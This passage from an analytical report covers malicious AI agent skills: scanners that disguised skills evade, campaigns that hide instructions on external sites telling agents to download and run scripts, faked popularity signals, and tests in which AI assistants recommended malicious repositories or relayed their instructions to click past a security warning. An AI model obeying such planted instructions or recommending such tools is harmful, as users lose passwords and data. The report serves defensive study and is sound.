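A scanner's accuracy depends heavily on whether attackers have tried to evade it. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested a range of scanners on 1,613 malicious skills from a marketplace archive. The best static scanner detected about 99% of the skills in their original form, but only about 10% after the researchers disguised them without changing what they did. The 99% figure overstates the scanner's accuracy because the researchers used only skills that at least one detector had already flagged.

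The same team built a scanner called SkillDetonate, which runs a skill in a sandbox and watches which files it opens and what it sends out. It detected 97% of attacks in an artificial test set and wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless skills. On real malicious skills it detected 87%, and disguising them made little difference. But it takes about two and a half minutes per skill, several times as long as a static scan. It can also only detect what the agent does during the test.

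Real attackers have also got past scanners. In November 2026 the security vendor AIR Security described a campaign it calls TrojanPony. The attackers copied popular skills for the coding agent Claude Code, presented them as improved versions, and added a program that steals passwords from Windows computers. IT之家 reported in *专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) that AIR had found the malware in 487 public code repositories by 26 November, including 413 copies of the malicious skills. One of the skills was still available on the marketplace skills.sh, where it had passed three separate scans. Nobody had submitted its malicious files to VirusTotal. Constantin reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026) that AIR had already got a harmless test skill of its own past scanners in June.

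Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 500 (5%) are malicious, and its scanner misses 13% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. The scanner passes 65 malicious skills and 9,310 good ones, so about 0.7% of the skills with a clean scan are malicious. Choosing from these skills cuts the user's risk to about a seventh of what it was.

Now suppose attackers disguise their skills and the scanner misses 90% of them. It passes 450 malicious skills and the same 9,310 good ones, so about 4.6% of the skills that pass are malicious. Installing one of the skills that pass is almost as risky as installing one without any scanning. The risk grows with each installation. A user who installs ten randomly chosen skills that passed has about a 7% chance of getting at least one malicious skill in the first case, and about 38% in the second.

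These inputs are illustrative. The 5% is near the top of the published range. One miss rate resembles SkillDetonate's on real skills, and the other resembles a static scanner's on disguised ones. The true share of malicious skills also affects how likely a warning is to be correct. With 5% malicious and a 13% miss rate, the scanner flags 625 skills, of which 190 are harmless. If only 0.3% were malicious, the same scanner would flag about 225, and nearly nine in ten of those would be harmless. Users who often see false warnings have some reason to ignore later ones.

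### Skills that change after the scan

Even a perfect scan covers only the version scanned. In August 2026 the security company Zenity described attackers who took advantage of this on skills.sh, which belongs to the cloud company Vercel. They copied existing skills and published them under similar names, at first without adding anything harmful for a scan to find. Once many people had installed the copies, the attackers added instructions telling the agent to collect passwords, access keys and configuration files and send them out, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

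One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but this total doesn't show how many people lost their passwords. It covers several skills and counts a person again each time they install a skill on another computer or reinstall it after a reset. Some installs may also predate the harmful instructions, and those copies would be dangerous only if they later received the update. Zenity could not say how many people the attack had harmed. It also found hundreds of empty listings whose names the attackers seemed to be reserving for later use.

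A skill's behaviour can change even when its own files do not, because many skills download other software when they run. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that listed such dependencies, and 99% of these did not require a specific version of at least one dependency. The skill may then download whatever version is newest. If an attacker takes over that software, the skill becomes dangerous without its author doing anything. In 75 cases, a dependency came from a web address that an outsider might be able to take over.

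Other skills depend on an online service that their author controls. ESET cites CreditClawAI, which gives an agent a credit card and a spending allowance. The author could change the service at any time to redirect purchases to themselves. ClawHub's daily scans can catch changes to a skill's files, but not changes to the online service. To protect against those, a user would need limits on what the skill can do while it runs.

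Removing a malicious skill from a marketplace does not remove it from users' computers. Vercel and Microsoft took down the skills Zenity had reported, but anyone who had installed one still had to delete it by hand. Even that may not be enough, since the attacker may already have their passwords. AIR Security recommends that anyone who has run a TrojanPony skill reinstall the computer's software and change all important passwords from a different device, according to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*.

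## What people go by when they choose an agent tool

Marketplace checks miss some malicious skills, so users still have to choose among the skills that pass. They usually see only the listing, which gives a name, an author, a description, a count of stars or downloads, and a scan result. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026), which introduces a skill-testing tool called SkillAudit, claims that people rely mainly on descriptions, stars and downloads, but doesn't measure this. An older survey supports part of the claim. In *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), Borges and Valente asked 791 developers, and three in four said they consider a project's stars before using or contributing to it.

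### When a signal is informative

A star count is a signal, meaning something users can see and take as evidence of something they can't see. A signal is informative only if it is harder for a bad tool to get than for a good one.

Suppose 5% of the skills in a marketplace are malicious. If 60% of the good skills but only 6% of the malicious ones have at least 1,000 downloads, then about 0.5% of the skills with that many downloads are malicious, so the count is well worth checking. If attackers can fake downloads so easily that 60% of malicious skills also reach 1,000, then 5% of popular skills are malicious, the same share as in the whole marketplace. If attackers fake enough downloads for every malicious skill to reach 1,000, the share rises to about 8%, and a user who picks a popular skill is more likely to get a malicious one than a user who picks at random.

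A signal can also be genuine without being evidence of safety. Thousands of people may like a skill that copies their passwords, because they can see whether it works but not what it sends out. SkillAudit's developers tested 226 top-ranked skills and found that a skill's risk was largely unrelated to how much it improved the agent's work. They rated more than 7% of the skills risky, but those skills aren't necessarily malicious, because the list of risks includes careless design.

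### Stars and download counts

Stars and downloads are easy to fake. When genuine, stars show that a project has attracted attention, and downloads show that people or programs have fetched it.

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, searched GitHub's records for suspicious patterns, such as many accounts starring the same projects at around the same time. They found that suspected fake stars rose rapidly in 2024, and that most of them promoted short-lived projects containing malware. The stars helped promote a project for less than two months, which is a problem for a company seeking lasting popularity but not for someone using malware to steal.

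According to *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, the download count is the first thing a user notices in ClawHub's search results, and skills with more downloads appear higher. Silverfort found a flaw that let anyone raise the count. VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill* reports that ClawHub counted downloads without requiring a login, limiting the rate or discarding repeats. One person with a short script could therefore have put a malicious skill at the top of its category.

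Orca Security found a similar weakness in a prominent marketplace for coding agents, where anyone could inflate a skill's install count by sending web requests without logging in. According to AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026), that marketplace scanned each skill when its author created it and did not scan it again until it became popular. An attacker could therefore publish a clean skill and make it malicious while it still had few users.

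A genuine install count can also mislead, because the tool may have changed since people installed it. TechRadar reported that the cloned skills Zenity found on skills.sh gained their installs while they were still harmless.

Attackers may not need many stars to make a malicious tool look trustworthy. In a campaign called FakeGit, they set up about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories (project pages), more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026). One copied the name and layout of a project with over 67,000 stars. The copy had only 63, but that might have reassured someone who had never seen the original and thought it was a small tool.

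### Someone else's word

An author's name is good evidence if the author has a reputation to lose and actually published the tool, but the name alone doesn't show who published it. One FakeGit account had a username one character different from a known developer's and copied that developer's profile before publishing a malicious MCP server. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out that any author can type "verified" or "official" into a description, so those words are no better as evidence where the marketplace doesn't control them.

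A user can confirm a vendor's name by starting from the vendor's own website and following its link to the tool. An attacker can defeat this check by breaking into the vendor's website, account or release process, as happened to Cline, but that takes far more work than registering a similar name. The user also has to make sure the tool they checked isn't replaced later, because in the marketplace Orca studied, installing a second skill with the same name silently replaced the first.

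A listing in a known collection is evidence that somebody accepted the tool, but its value depends on whether and how that person checked it first. FakeGit repositories had more than 600 listings on public registries. Some registries copied the attacker's description, including the malicious download link, so users who found the tool there would have seen that link on a site they recognised.

Other collections have curators who are accountable to the people using them. Lucas Palma, a product security manager at the digital bank Nubank, told an AI Engineer conference that his team reviews skills before the bank's developers receive them. An attacker would have to deceive a reviewer whose job is to look for attacks. Home users rarely have anyone to review skills for them.

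An attacker can buy stars more easily than a friend's recommendation, which requires winning over someone the user knows. Researchers don't seem to have measured how often people install agent tools on a friend's advice. The advice is good evidence that the tool works but weaker evidence that it is safe, unless the friend has inspected it. If ten friends all chose a tool for its download count, their recommendations add little evidence beyond that count.

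### Scan badges, permission lists and readable code

A scan badge is evidence that a particular scanner found nothing seriously wrong with a particular version of a tool. ClawHub's *Instagram Video Editor Fiverr* (2026) is the scan report for a video-editing skill. In it, GPT-5 mini, a small language model, rated version 1.0.0 "benign" with high confidence on 21 April 2026. A user who reads only the badge would miss the part most relevant to their privacy, a warning below the verdict that the skill sends users' videos to another company's servers and should not be used for private footage.

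The security company Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's scanner and several others in June 2026, and concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes, according to The Hacker News (2026). A scanner may cause more trouble for honest developers whose skills need broad access than for attackers who have tested their skills against it.

Few skills have permission lists, and the lists are often incomplete. They also have a similar problem, because a dishonest author can leave out a permission to make a skill look safer than an honest competitor's. Bhardwaj (2026) notes in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that MCP servers describe the inputs and outputs of their tools but not the access they need, so a server that offers to search files may also run shell commands.

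Accurate lists might not help much either, judging by Android phones. Android used to show an app's permissions before installation, and the operating system enforced the list. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found in *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In their online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

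Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues (2012) interviewed Android users in two cities for *A Conundrum of Permissions*. The interviewees generally read the permission lists but didn't understand them, and they believed that app marketplaces tested apps and rejected bad ones. The studies differ on how many people read the lists, perhaps because people overstate how careful they are in interviews, but each found that few understood them. In 2015 Android began asking for sensitive permissions while an app was in use instead of at installation.

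Readable source code lets users check a tool for themselves, and some people trust small programs for this reason. But code can be public without anyone having read it, and an attacker can publish code as easily as anyone else. A reader also has to recognise what is wrong with the code, which can be difficult even in a short text file.

### AIR's test skill

The harmless test skill that AIR Security got past scanners in June 2026 showed how easily a single tool can collect most of these signals. The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to design a web page for the user's business with Stitch, Google's design tool. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reports that AIR aimed it at people without technical training and said the experiment took less than an hour to prepare.

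AIR needed stars for its skill, so it proposed adding the skill to a GitHub collection that had about 36,000 stars and 156 skills. The maintainers accepted the proposal after a few days. GitHub counts stars for a whole repository, so the new skill appeared with all 36,000 stars, although nobody had given any of them for that skill.

The skill also had to pass scanners. It told the agent to install Stitch's software by following instructions on a website, stitch-design.ai. AIR owned that address (Google's tool is at stitch.withgoogle.com), but at first it redirected visitors to Google's genuine instructions. The scanners examined only the files in the skill's folder, and every one AIR tried, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and the ones on skills.sh, passed the skill.

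Hoppe, who works for a German training company, read the skill's file on GitHub, where it was still available in September 2026. He found no malicious lines in it. It contains instructions to treat the website as the "ground truth", install whatever is missing, and avoid bothering the user with technical details, all of which are sensible for new software. Only the website address was wrong, so even a careful reader would have needed to know Google's real address for Stitch to spot the problem.

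AIR paid for an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR put instructions on the website for agents to download and run a script. The script only emailed the user's address to AIR, but a real attacker could have made it read files.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. It counted the emails the script sent back. If the count is right, the emails show that the agents ran the code, which is better evidence than a download count. But no outsider has confirmed the number, and AIR was launching its own marketplace of vetted skills when it published the result, as The Hacker News points out.

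The experiment shows that an attacker can obtain these signals, but not that they persuaded anyone. AIR did not compare its skill with an identical one that had no stars or scans. Many of the users came from an advertisement and may never have looked at the stars or scans.

### What users say they weigh

User studies offer some evidence about what matters to people, though mostly about the agent itself and not its add-ons. In *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, Du (2026) asked 436 people who had used OpenClaw to rate statements such as "Using OpenClaw is a good idea" from 1 to 5. Du then fitted a model in which beliefs about the agent affect a person's attitude and distrust, which affect their intention to keep using it.

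The model's path coefficients measure the strength of each link. A coefficient of 0.49 means that when one rating is a standard deviation higher, the other is on average 0.49 standard deviations higher, with the other factors in that part of the model held constant.

| Link in the model | Path coefficient |
|---|---|
| Advantage over other tools → favourable attitude | 0.32 |
| Perceived intelligence → favourable attitude | 0.27 |
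| Perceived personalisation → favourable attitude | 0.21 |
| Perceived risk → distrust | 0.28 |
| Privacy concern → distrust | 0.24 |
| Difficulty of understanding how it works → distrust | 0.19 |
| Favourable attitude → intention to continue | 0.49 |
| Distrust → intention to continue | −0.22 |

Multiplying the coefficients along a path gives the indirect link between a belief and the intention. This is 0.32 × 0.49, or about 0.16, for advantage over other tools, and 0.28 × −0.22, or about −0.06, for perceived risk. In this model, perceived advantage therefore matters about two and a half times as much as perceived risk. Advantage also has a stronger simple correlation with intention (0.69) than risk does (−0.29).

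Du surveyed only people who had already used OpenClaw, which is the main weakness of this result. The survey missed anyone who read about the risks and decided against installing it, which probably makes risk look less important than it is. The respondents were also mostly young and highly educated, with 53% under 30 and 59% holding a postgraduate degree. They were asked at a single point in time whether they intended to keep using the agent, so the survey cannot show what caused them to install it. Du did not ask about stars, authors or scans.

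Ma and colleagues analysed Reddit posts that people had written without a questionnaire to prompt them. A language model sorted the posts by what the user cared about. Almost 72% concerned whether the agent worked reliably, what it could do by itself, or what it cost. The rest concerned what it could access, whether the user could review its actions, and who was able to use it.

Users who valued the agent's independence often wrote about letting it do more. One was arranging a phone number for the agent and "access to a debit card with access to capital". But in posts about security, privacy or control over access, OpenClaw had supported what the user cared about in only 44% of cases.

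Cost was a common disappointment. Of 18 aspects of the agent, users were least satisfied with its use of paid resources. In that area, OpenClaw had supported what they cared about in 35% of posts. Many objected more to unexpected charges than to the price. One user found that the agent was calling a paid model 48 times a day just to check whether anything was scheduled. Users comparing tools by their listings would probably not learn about such charges before installing one.

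About two-thirds of posts about approving or interrupting the agent's actions were positive, but when users described the work of supervising it, their experience was mostly negative. People may like having control and still resent the effort it takes.

Ma and colleagues counted posts, so one person who posted often could count many times, and their data also includes few people who never installed OpenClaw. How often people post about a topic is also a poor measure of how much it affects their decisions. People post about a bill when it arrives, but they can't post about a password theft they haven't noticed. Both studies are still consistent with people choosing an agent mainly for what it can do and paying less attention to evidence about its safety.

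### A trust score, tested on a cloned skill

One proposed remedy is to combine the signals into a number. Bhardwaj's score for a skill has four parts, each between 0 and 1. Provenance (P) measures how well the author's identity is established, and behaviour (B) is the result of a scan. Community (C) reflects use, age and reviews, and history (H) reflects past security problems. The default formula is

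T = 0.3P + 0.3B + 0.2C + 0.2H

Bhardwaj gives provenance and behaviour more weight than community and history because the last two take time to build up. Scores below 0.25 carry the label "unsigned", those from 0.25 "signed", those from 0.50 "community verified", and those from 0.75 "formally verified".

Suppose an attacker copies a popular skill, publishes it anonymously under a similar name, and hides the attack behind a web link as AIR did. The clone gets 0 for provenance and 0 for community. It gets 1 for behaviour if the scan finds nothing, and 1 for history because a new skill has no security problems on record. The table compares the clone with the original.

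| Skill | P | B | C | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, verified author | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Original, anonymous author | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Clone on its first day | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clone with some faked use | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |

The score ranks both originals above the clone, which helps anyone comparing them. But the clone starts at 0.5, so it is labeled "community verified" before it has any users. Scoring an empty history as 0 would lower the clone's score to 0.3, but the label would then be "signed", although nobody had signed it.

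The score also halves about every 69 days without an update, which is reasonable because neglected software accumulates flaws. An original tool by an anonymous author would drop from 0.7 to 0.5 in 34 days, and a new clone would then rank above it. The attacker could keep the clone's score up with trivial updates.

Bhardwaj proves that additional positive evidence never lowers a skill's score, so authors have no reason to avoid improving their work. The proof also applies to false evidence, and an attacker who fakes downloads raises C and therefore the score. The formula also multiplies a skill's score by that of its least trusted dependency, but only other skills count as dependencies, so a link to a website doesn't lower the clone's score.

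A stricter rule would set a separate minimum for provenance, whatever the total. The clone would then fail, but so would every skill by an honest author who prefers to stay anonymous. Adding the parts together avoids that because strong signals can make up for weak ones, but it also means an attacker can supply whichever signals are easiest to fake.

### When the agent chooses

Users increasingly let the agent compare tools for them. *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, the marketplace SkillsMP listed over four million skill files and ClawHub over 85,000 skills. Nobody can compare that many by hand. An agent can also read a skill's entire folder in seconds, which few users would do, so it could in principle choose better than they would.

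AI assistants may recommend malicious tools to users who ask what to install, according to tests by the security company Island reported by Help Net Security. When Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart, both gave the same malicious FakeGit repository as their top recommendation, though nobody had shown them a link to it. When Island asked Claude Code for a skill for writing cinematic prompts, it recommended a legitimate one but also passed on a malicious repository's instructions, which told the user to download a program and click past a Windows security warning. In other runs, Claude Code examined the same repository more closely and refused to recommend it. The report gives no failure rate, but a user who asks only once can't tell whether they got the safe response.

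An agent choosing a tool relies on many of the same signals as a person, and an attacker can write the tool's description specifically for the agent. A false claim that persuades one copy of an agent may persuade every other user's copy too. According to VPNCentral, agents that pick skills by popularity were also exposed to ClawHub's download flaw.

Chen and colleagues go further and propose that the agent select a whole set of skills. Their procedure, Skill-Composer, breaks a request into requirements, searches several marketplaces, and discards skills that duplicate one another. When asked for a script to chart monthly sales from a spreadsheet, for example, it found 24 candidates and selected three. It compared them only on what they could do and how well. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure does not consider security at any step, and that users cannot see whether the selected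 skills passed comparable checks.

If the agent then installs the set without asking, the user never decides about any particular author or skill, only to rely on the agent's judgment, including for skills that don't exist yet. If the agent asks first, the user can still refuse, but may be relying on a summary written by the same agent that has just picked the skills because of the attacker's description. Island advises companies to build a catalogue of reviewed skills and MCP servers. If the agent could use only that catalogue, the user would just have to decide whose catalogue to use, which is manageable.

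## Why people may trust code they generated over a tool someone else wrote

A user who trusts neither a marketplace nor anyone's catalogue can have a language model write the tool instead. Self-generated code is code that a user had a model write for their own use, whether or not they have read it. Choosing it can look inconsistent. Some people refuse to run OpenClaw because its developers had AI write so much of it, but give the same access to their mailbox and files to a program that a model, possibly the same one, wrote for them.

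### Two developers who were wary of OpenClaw

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" to mean describing a program to a model and accepting the code it writes with little or no reading. In February 2026 he bought a small computer to try out agents like OpenClaw, but he was reluctant to give his private data and keys to OpenClaw's roughly 400,000 lines of code. Willison's *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (2026) quotes him as being "a bit sus'd" about running it.

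Broad access alone did not put him off. In January he had connected an agent to his home. By March it controlled the lights, heating, pool and security system, took instructions over WhatsApp, and messaged him when a camera spotted a delivery truck, according to Fortune (2026).

Gavriel Cohen, a developer with more than ten years' experience, found that OpenClaw had copied all his WhatsApp messages to his computer as unencrypted text, including ones unrelated to the work he had given it, according to OpenClaw Report (2026). He could not sleep well while software he didn't understand had access to his life, as dsebastien puts it in *NanoClaw*. So he vibe-coded his own agent over a weekend to replace it, for his own use. He released it as NanoClaw on 31 January 2026, and it had over 7,000 GitHub stars little more than a week later, according to VentureBeat.

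NanoClaw was self-generated code only while Cohen was its sole user. Anyone else who installs it gets a third-party tool that a model largely wrote, and the same is true of OpenClaw. Karpathy still liked NanoClaw, writing after "a quick skim" that its core "fits into both my head and that of AI agents" and noting that it runs everything in containers, a kind of sandbox. His reaction is therefore at least as good evidence that people prefer readable programs as that they prefer their own.

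Karpathy came closer to preferring self-generated code a month later. On 24 March 2026, news spread that a version of LiteLLM, a popular library for connecting programs to language models, contained malware that steals information. *The many failures leading to the LiteLLM compromise* (Corbet, 2026) reports that people had downloaded that version thousands of times. According to *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack*, Karpathy suggested that developers have a model "yoink" simple functions into their own code instead of installing a whole library for them. Generating a simple function is a much smaller task than generating a whole agent.

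### How large NanoClaw is

The case for NanoClaw rests partly on its size, but published counts range from 500 to 29,300 lines. The counts are mostly compatible, because the program grew and people counted different parts of it. Cohen described its early history in Koetsier's interview, *NanoClaw is a new OpenClaw, but safer*. The latest count comes from NanoCo, the company that now maintains the program.

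| Date | Source | What the figure covers | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Cohen, in Koetsier | First working version, without containers | About 500 |
| January 2026 | Cohen, in Koetsier | The same program with containers | About 1,500 |
| Early 2026 | Cohen, in Koetsier | The program after further additions | About 3,000 |
| February 2026 | Karpathy, in Willison | The "core engine" | About 4,000 |
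| October 2026 | NanoCo | All the TypeScript code that runs | About 29,300 |

VentureBeat reported 500 lines for NanoClaw's "core logic" when NanoClaw already used containers, so that figure was either out of date or left out part of the program. Most estimates for OpenClaw are between 400,000 and 500,000 lines, and one of 800,000 includes the outside libraries it depends on. NanoCo counts 434,453 lines in OpenClaw, and by that count NanoClaw has grown from under 1% of OpenClaw's size to about 7%.

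NanoClaw is still much smaller, but claims about how quickly someone can check it deserve scepticism. VentureBeat wrote that a person or an AI could audit the 500-line core in about eight minutes, or roughly one line a second. NanoCo now says that understanding NanoClaw takes an afternoon. If an afternoon is four hours, that is two lines a second. Anyone reading at that speed could learn how the program is organised, but would probably miss a subtle flaw.

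Cohen also argued that a model could check the code, because the whole project was about 36,000 tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text), less than a fifth of the 200,000 that he said Claude Opus could read at once. At the same number of tokens per line, today's version would be about 350,000 tokens, which exceeds that limit.

### Reasons a user could give

People who publish malicious skills want something from those who install them. A script that a model writes at the user's request normally has no such person behind it, so the user avoids campaigns like ClawHavoc, in which attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub. This is a good reason to be wary of strangers' skills but a weaker reason to avoid OpenClaw, since neither Karpathy nor Cohen accused its developers of wanting to harm anyone. The reasoning also holds only if no outsider's code gets into the user's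 program. A model asked for an email tool may well import libraries, and LiteLLM's users got malware from a library they had good reason to trust. The model may also pick a hostile component, as Gemini and ChatGPT did when they recommended a malicious MCP server to Island's testers.

Code that people generate themselves can also leave out whatever they don't need. Someone who only uses Telegram doesn't need OpenClaw's connections to other chat apps, and such connections accounted for a quarter of the security advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified. NanoClaw's contributors follow the same principle by writing skills that tell the user's coding agent how to add Telegram or Gmail, so each copy contains only what its owner asked for.

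But a program with few features can still have broad access, like the 100-line harness whose only tool runs shell commands. A short self-generated script that searches the whole mailbox to answer the landlord is exposed to instructions in his emails, just as OpenClaw is.

A third reason is that the user can read a short program. Large open-source projects get some protection from having many readers over many years. Cohen argues that OpenClaw lacks this, because hundreds of contributors produced half a million lines within weeks and its creator has said he doesn't really look at the code. Cohen doesn't read all of his own AI-written code either. He says code that checks who is logging in needs to be read line by line, while code for a pop-up window can go unread because a mistake there does little damage. He can make that distinction because he has years of experience, but many users of agents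 have none.

Even trained people often don't read most of the code they generate. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) surveyed 33 software students who had built applications in pairs with coding agents. Most were near the end of their degree, and 64% had worked in software development. They had read a median of 30% of the generated code before adding it to their project, and only 36% believed they could judge whether such code was correct. The assignment required 100,000 lines within a week, which did little to encourage careful reading. But most teams ignored or missed that target, and the median project had 11,115 lines, well under half the current size of NanoClaw.

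The user may also want a program that nobody else can update. The attack on Cline reached users through an official release, and a similar attack could not have reached a program that existed only on its owner's computer. However, when someone reports a flaw in OpenClaw, its maintainers can fix it for everybody, while the owner of a self-generated program with the same flaw may never hear about it. The owner also has to keep the program's libraries at fixed versions, or a hostile update can arrive through one of them. Anyone willing to do that can usually keep a third-party tool at a fixed version too.

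Finally, users can change code they generated. Cohen describes installing a Spotify plugin on a sports watch and being disappointed that it doesn't support playlists. With NanoClaw, he says, the user asks a coding agent to add a missing feature. The user could also ask it to remove something risky, such as the ability to delete email. This makes the program safer only if the user can tell that the agent made the change correctly. Of the students Pinto and colleagues surveyed, 55% could not have modified their own project without the agent, so they controlled it only as long as the agent did what they asked.

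Among the arguments for trusting self-generated code, only the one about hostile authors depends on who wrote the code, leaving aside how secure the code turns out to be. The other arguments apply equally to a short third-party program that has few permissions and that the user can edit and keep at a fixed version. NanoCo promotes NanoClaw on much the same grounds, and tells users to make their own copy and have a coding agent adapt it. A user who gives only these other arguments, but still rejects such a program because a stranger published it, probably has another reason.

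### What older experiments suggest

Psychologists and economists have found several reasons why people might favour something they made, chose or can change. Their experiments did not involve installing software, so the results can suggest explanations for the preference but can't show which is right.

One candidate is betrayal aversion, a stronger dislike of losing through another person's choice than of losing the same amount by chance. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*, let participants take a sure payoff of 10 or leave the outcome to a partner. The partner could give both of them 15, or take 22 and leave the participant 8. Participants stated the lowest probability of a fair partner at which they would take the risk. Someone who cared only about their own average payoff would need a probability p for which

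15p + 8(1 − p) = 10

which gives p = 2/7, or about 29%. When a random draw decided between the same outcomes, participants asked for 32% on average. When the partner decided, they asked for 54%. They could lose no more money in the second case, so the extra 22 percentage points suggest how much they minded being betrayed.

A user who feels the same way would rather risk a bug in their own script than an equally likely theft by a skill's author, even if both would expose the same passwords. The reaction may be stronger when the tool is supposed to protect the user. In *Betrayal Aversion* (2003), Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between pairs of air bags, smoke alarms and vaccines. Most chose the product with the greater overall risk when the safer one had a 0.01% chance of causing the harm it was meant to prevent. When the safer product instead had an equally small risk of another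 kind, most chose it. Some of the malicious skills that Koi found betrayed users in this way by posing as security scanners.

Betrayal aversion may explain the fear of a dishonest author, but it is a weaker explanation for Karpathy's and Cohen's complaints about OpenClaw, which were about careless engineering and the program's size. It also doesn't necessarily favour self-generated code, since a user may also feel betrayed by a model whose script for tidying a folder deletes the family photographs.

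*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can adjust its forecasts. Participants were paid to forecast students' test results accurately, using either their own judgment or an algorithm that they were told was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the algorithm when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, about 70% chose the algorithm whether the limit on adjustments was 2, 5 or 10 percentiles, compared with 47% of those who couldn't adjust the forecasts.

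The participants had not written the algorithm, so this result gives as much reason to expect trust in a third-party tool that users can edit as in code they generated themselves. It also suggests that a little control may reassure people too much. A user who has had a coding agent change how the assistant greets them may feel more comfortable giving it access to their mailbox, though the change doesn't affect what it can do there.

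People also value what they have worked on. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Norton, Mochon and Ariely had some participants assemble a plain storage box and others inspect an assembled one. The builders bid $0.78 on average to keep their box, and the others bid $0.48. The effect depended on finishing. In a later experiment, people who completed a box bid $1.46, while those who had to stop halfway bid $0.59. Someone who has spent a weekend getting a model to produce a working agent might overrate it in the same way. However, the bids didn't measure trust, and people can like something they built without relying on it. A user of a coding agent also does far less of the building than these participants did.

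Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975) suggests that choosing something can be enough to make people more confident in it. Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, and some picked their own while others were given one. When someone later offered to buy the tickets, those who had picked theirs asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. A user who has chosen an agent's features, wording and name may likewise feel safer using it. Some of these choices do reduce the risk, such as leaving out the ability to send email, but the user may not distinguish them from choices that don't, such as the name.

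### Whether AI-written code feels like the user's own

A sense of ownership can explain why people trust code they generated with a model only if they feel that the code is theirs. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave computer science students, most of them beginners, three short programming tasks and either ChatGPT or ordinary web search to help. The 29 students with ChatGPT considered 44.6% of the code they submitted their own on average, compared with 80.8% for the 26 with web search. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line they had submitted, compared with 85% of the web search group.

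This weakens the ownership explanation but doesn't refute it. The students with web search had mostly written their code themselves, whereas a user choosing an agent compares a model's code with a stranger's. The stranger's code presumably feels hardly theirs, so 44.6% could still be a large advantage. The students also had little reason to feel attached to their programs, because the researchers had decided what each one should do. About half of those with ChatGPT pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the answer.

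People who choose what to build seem to base their sense of ownership on the idea. The professionals interviewed for *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) attributed ownership to whoever defined the intent and guided the process. The students in Pinto and colleagues' survey, who had chosen their own applications, credited themselves with a median of 50% of the ideas but 20% of the code. Only 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs, while 52% agreed that it reflected their ideas. One student compared themselves to an engineer and the AI to a bricklayer. The students may have overestimated their share of the ideas, since the agents had added 69% of the specifications, the documents meant to set those ideas out.

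People can also feel more ownership of code without understanding it better. In the 14 pairs where Pinto and colleagues could make the comparison, the partner who had entered more of the changes usually felt more ownership (a median of 3.64 against 2.71 on a five-point scale) but did not report knowing the code significantly better. A user who has directed an agent for weeks could likewise feel that the program is theirs with little idea of what it does with their passwords. The evidence is thin, because the researchers ran many exploratory comparisons and the difference in ownership only just reached statistical significance. Students who had read more of the code also tended to report more ownership, so the feeling is not always misplaced.

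The effort people put into a prompt may also affect how much they feel they own the result. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026), 29 people wrote prompts for AI-generated short stories. To submit a short prompt, they had to hold down a button or move a slider up and down many times, which they could avoid by writing more. They wrote longer prompts than with an ordinary button and felt more ownership of the stories. In a second experiment, AI suggestions made the prompts even longer but did not increase ownership further. If code works the same way, someone who types one sentence and gets an agent back should feel less attached to it than Cohen did after his weekend.

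People can accept accountability for code without feeling that they own it. In *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026), developers programmed with AI assistants at three levels of autonomy. The more the AI contributed, the less the developers felt the code was theirs, and they also felt less responsible for it at the two higher levels. But their willingness to accept accountability for software in actual use stayed about the same. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, reports that the study had 30 participants and argues that feeling ownership, claiming authorship and accepting responsibility can be separate judgments.

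Remaining accountable for a program could raise or lower a user's trust in it. A user who expects to answer for the program has a reason to check it, but also has nobody else to blame if it fails, which may make failure easier to accept in advance. Accountability doesn't give a user the ability to check the program. In the survey by Pinto and colleagues, 17 students felt responsible for defects in their project, and six of them could not have modified it without the agent.

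### An experiment that would separate the explanations

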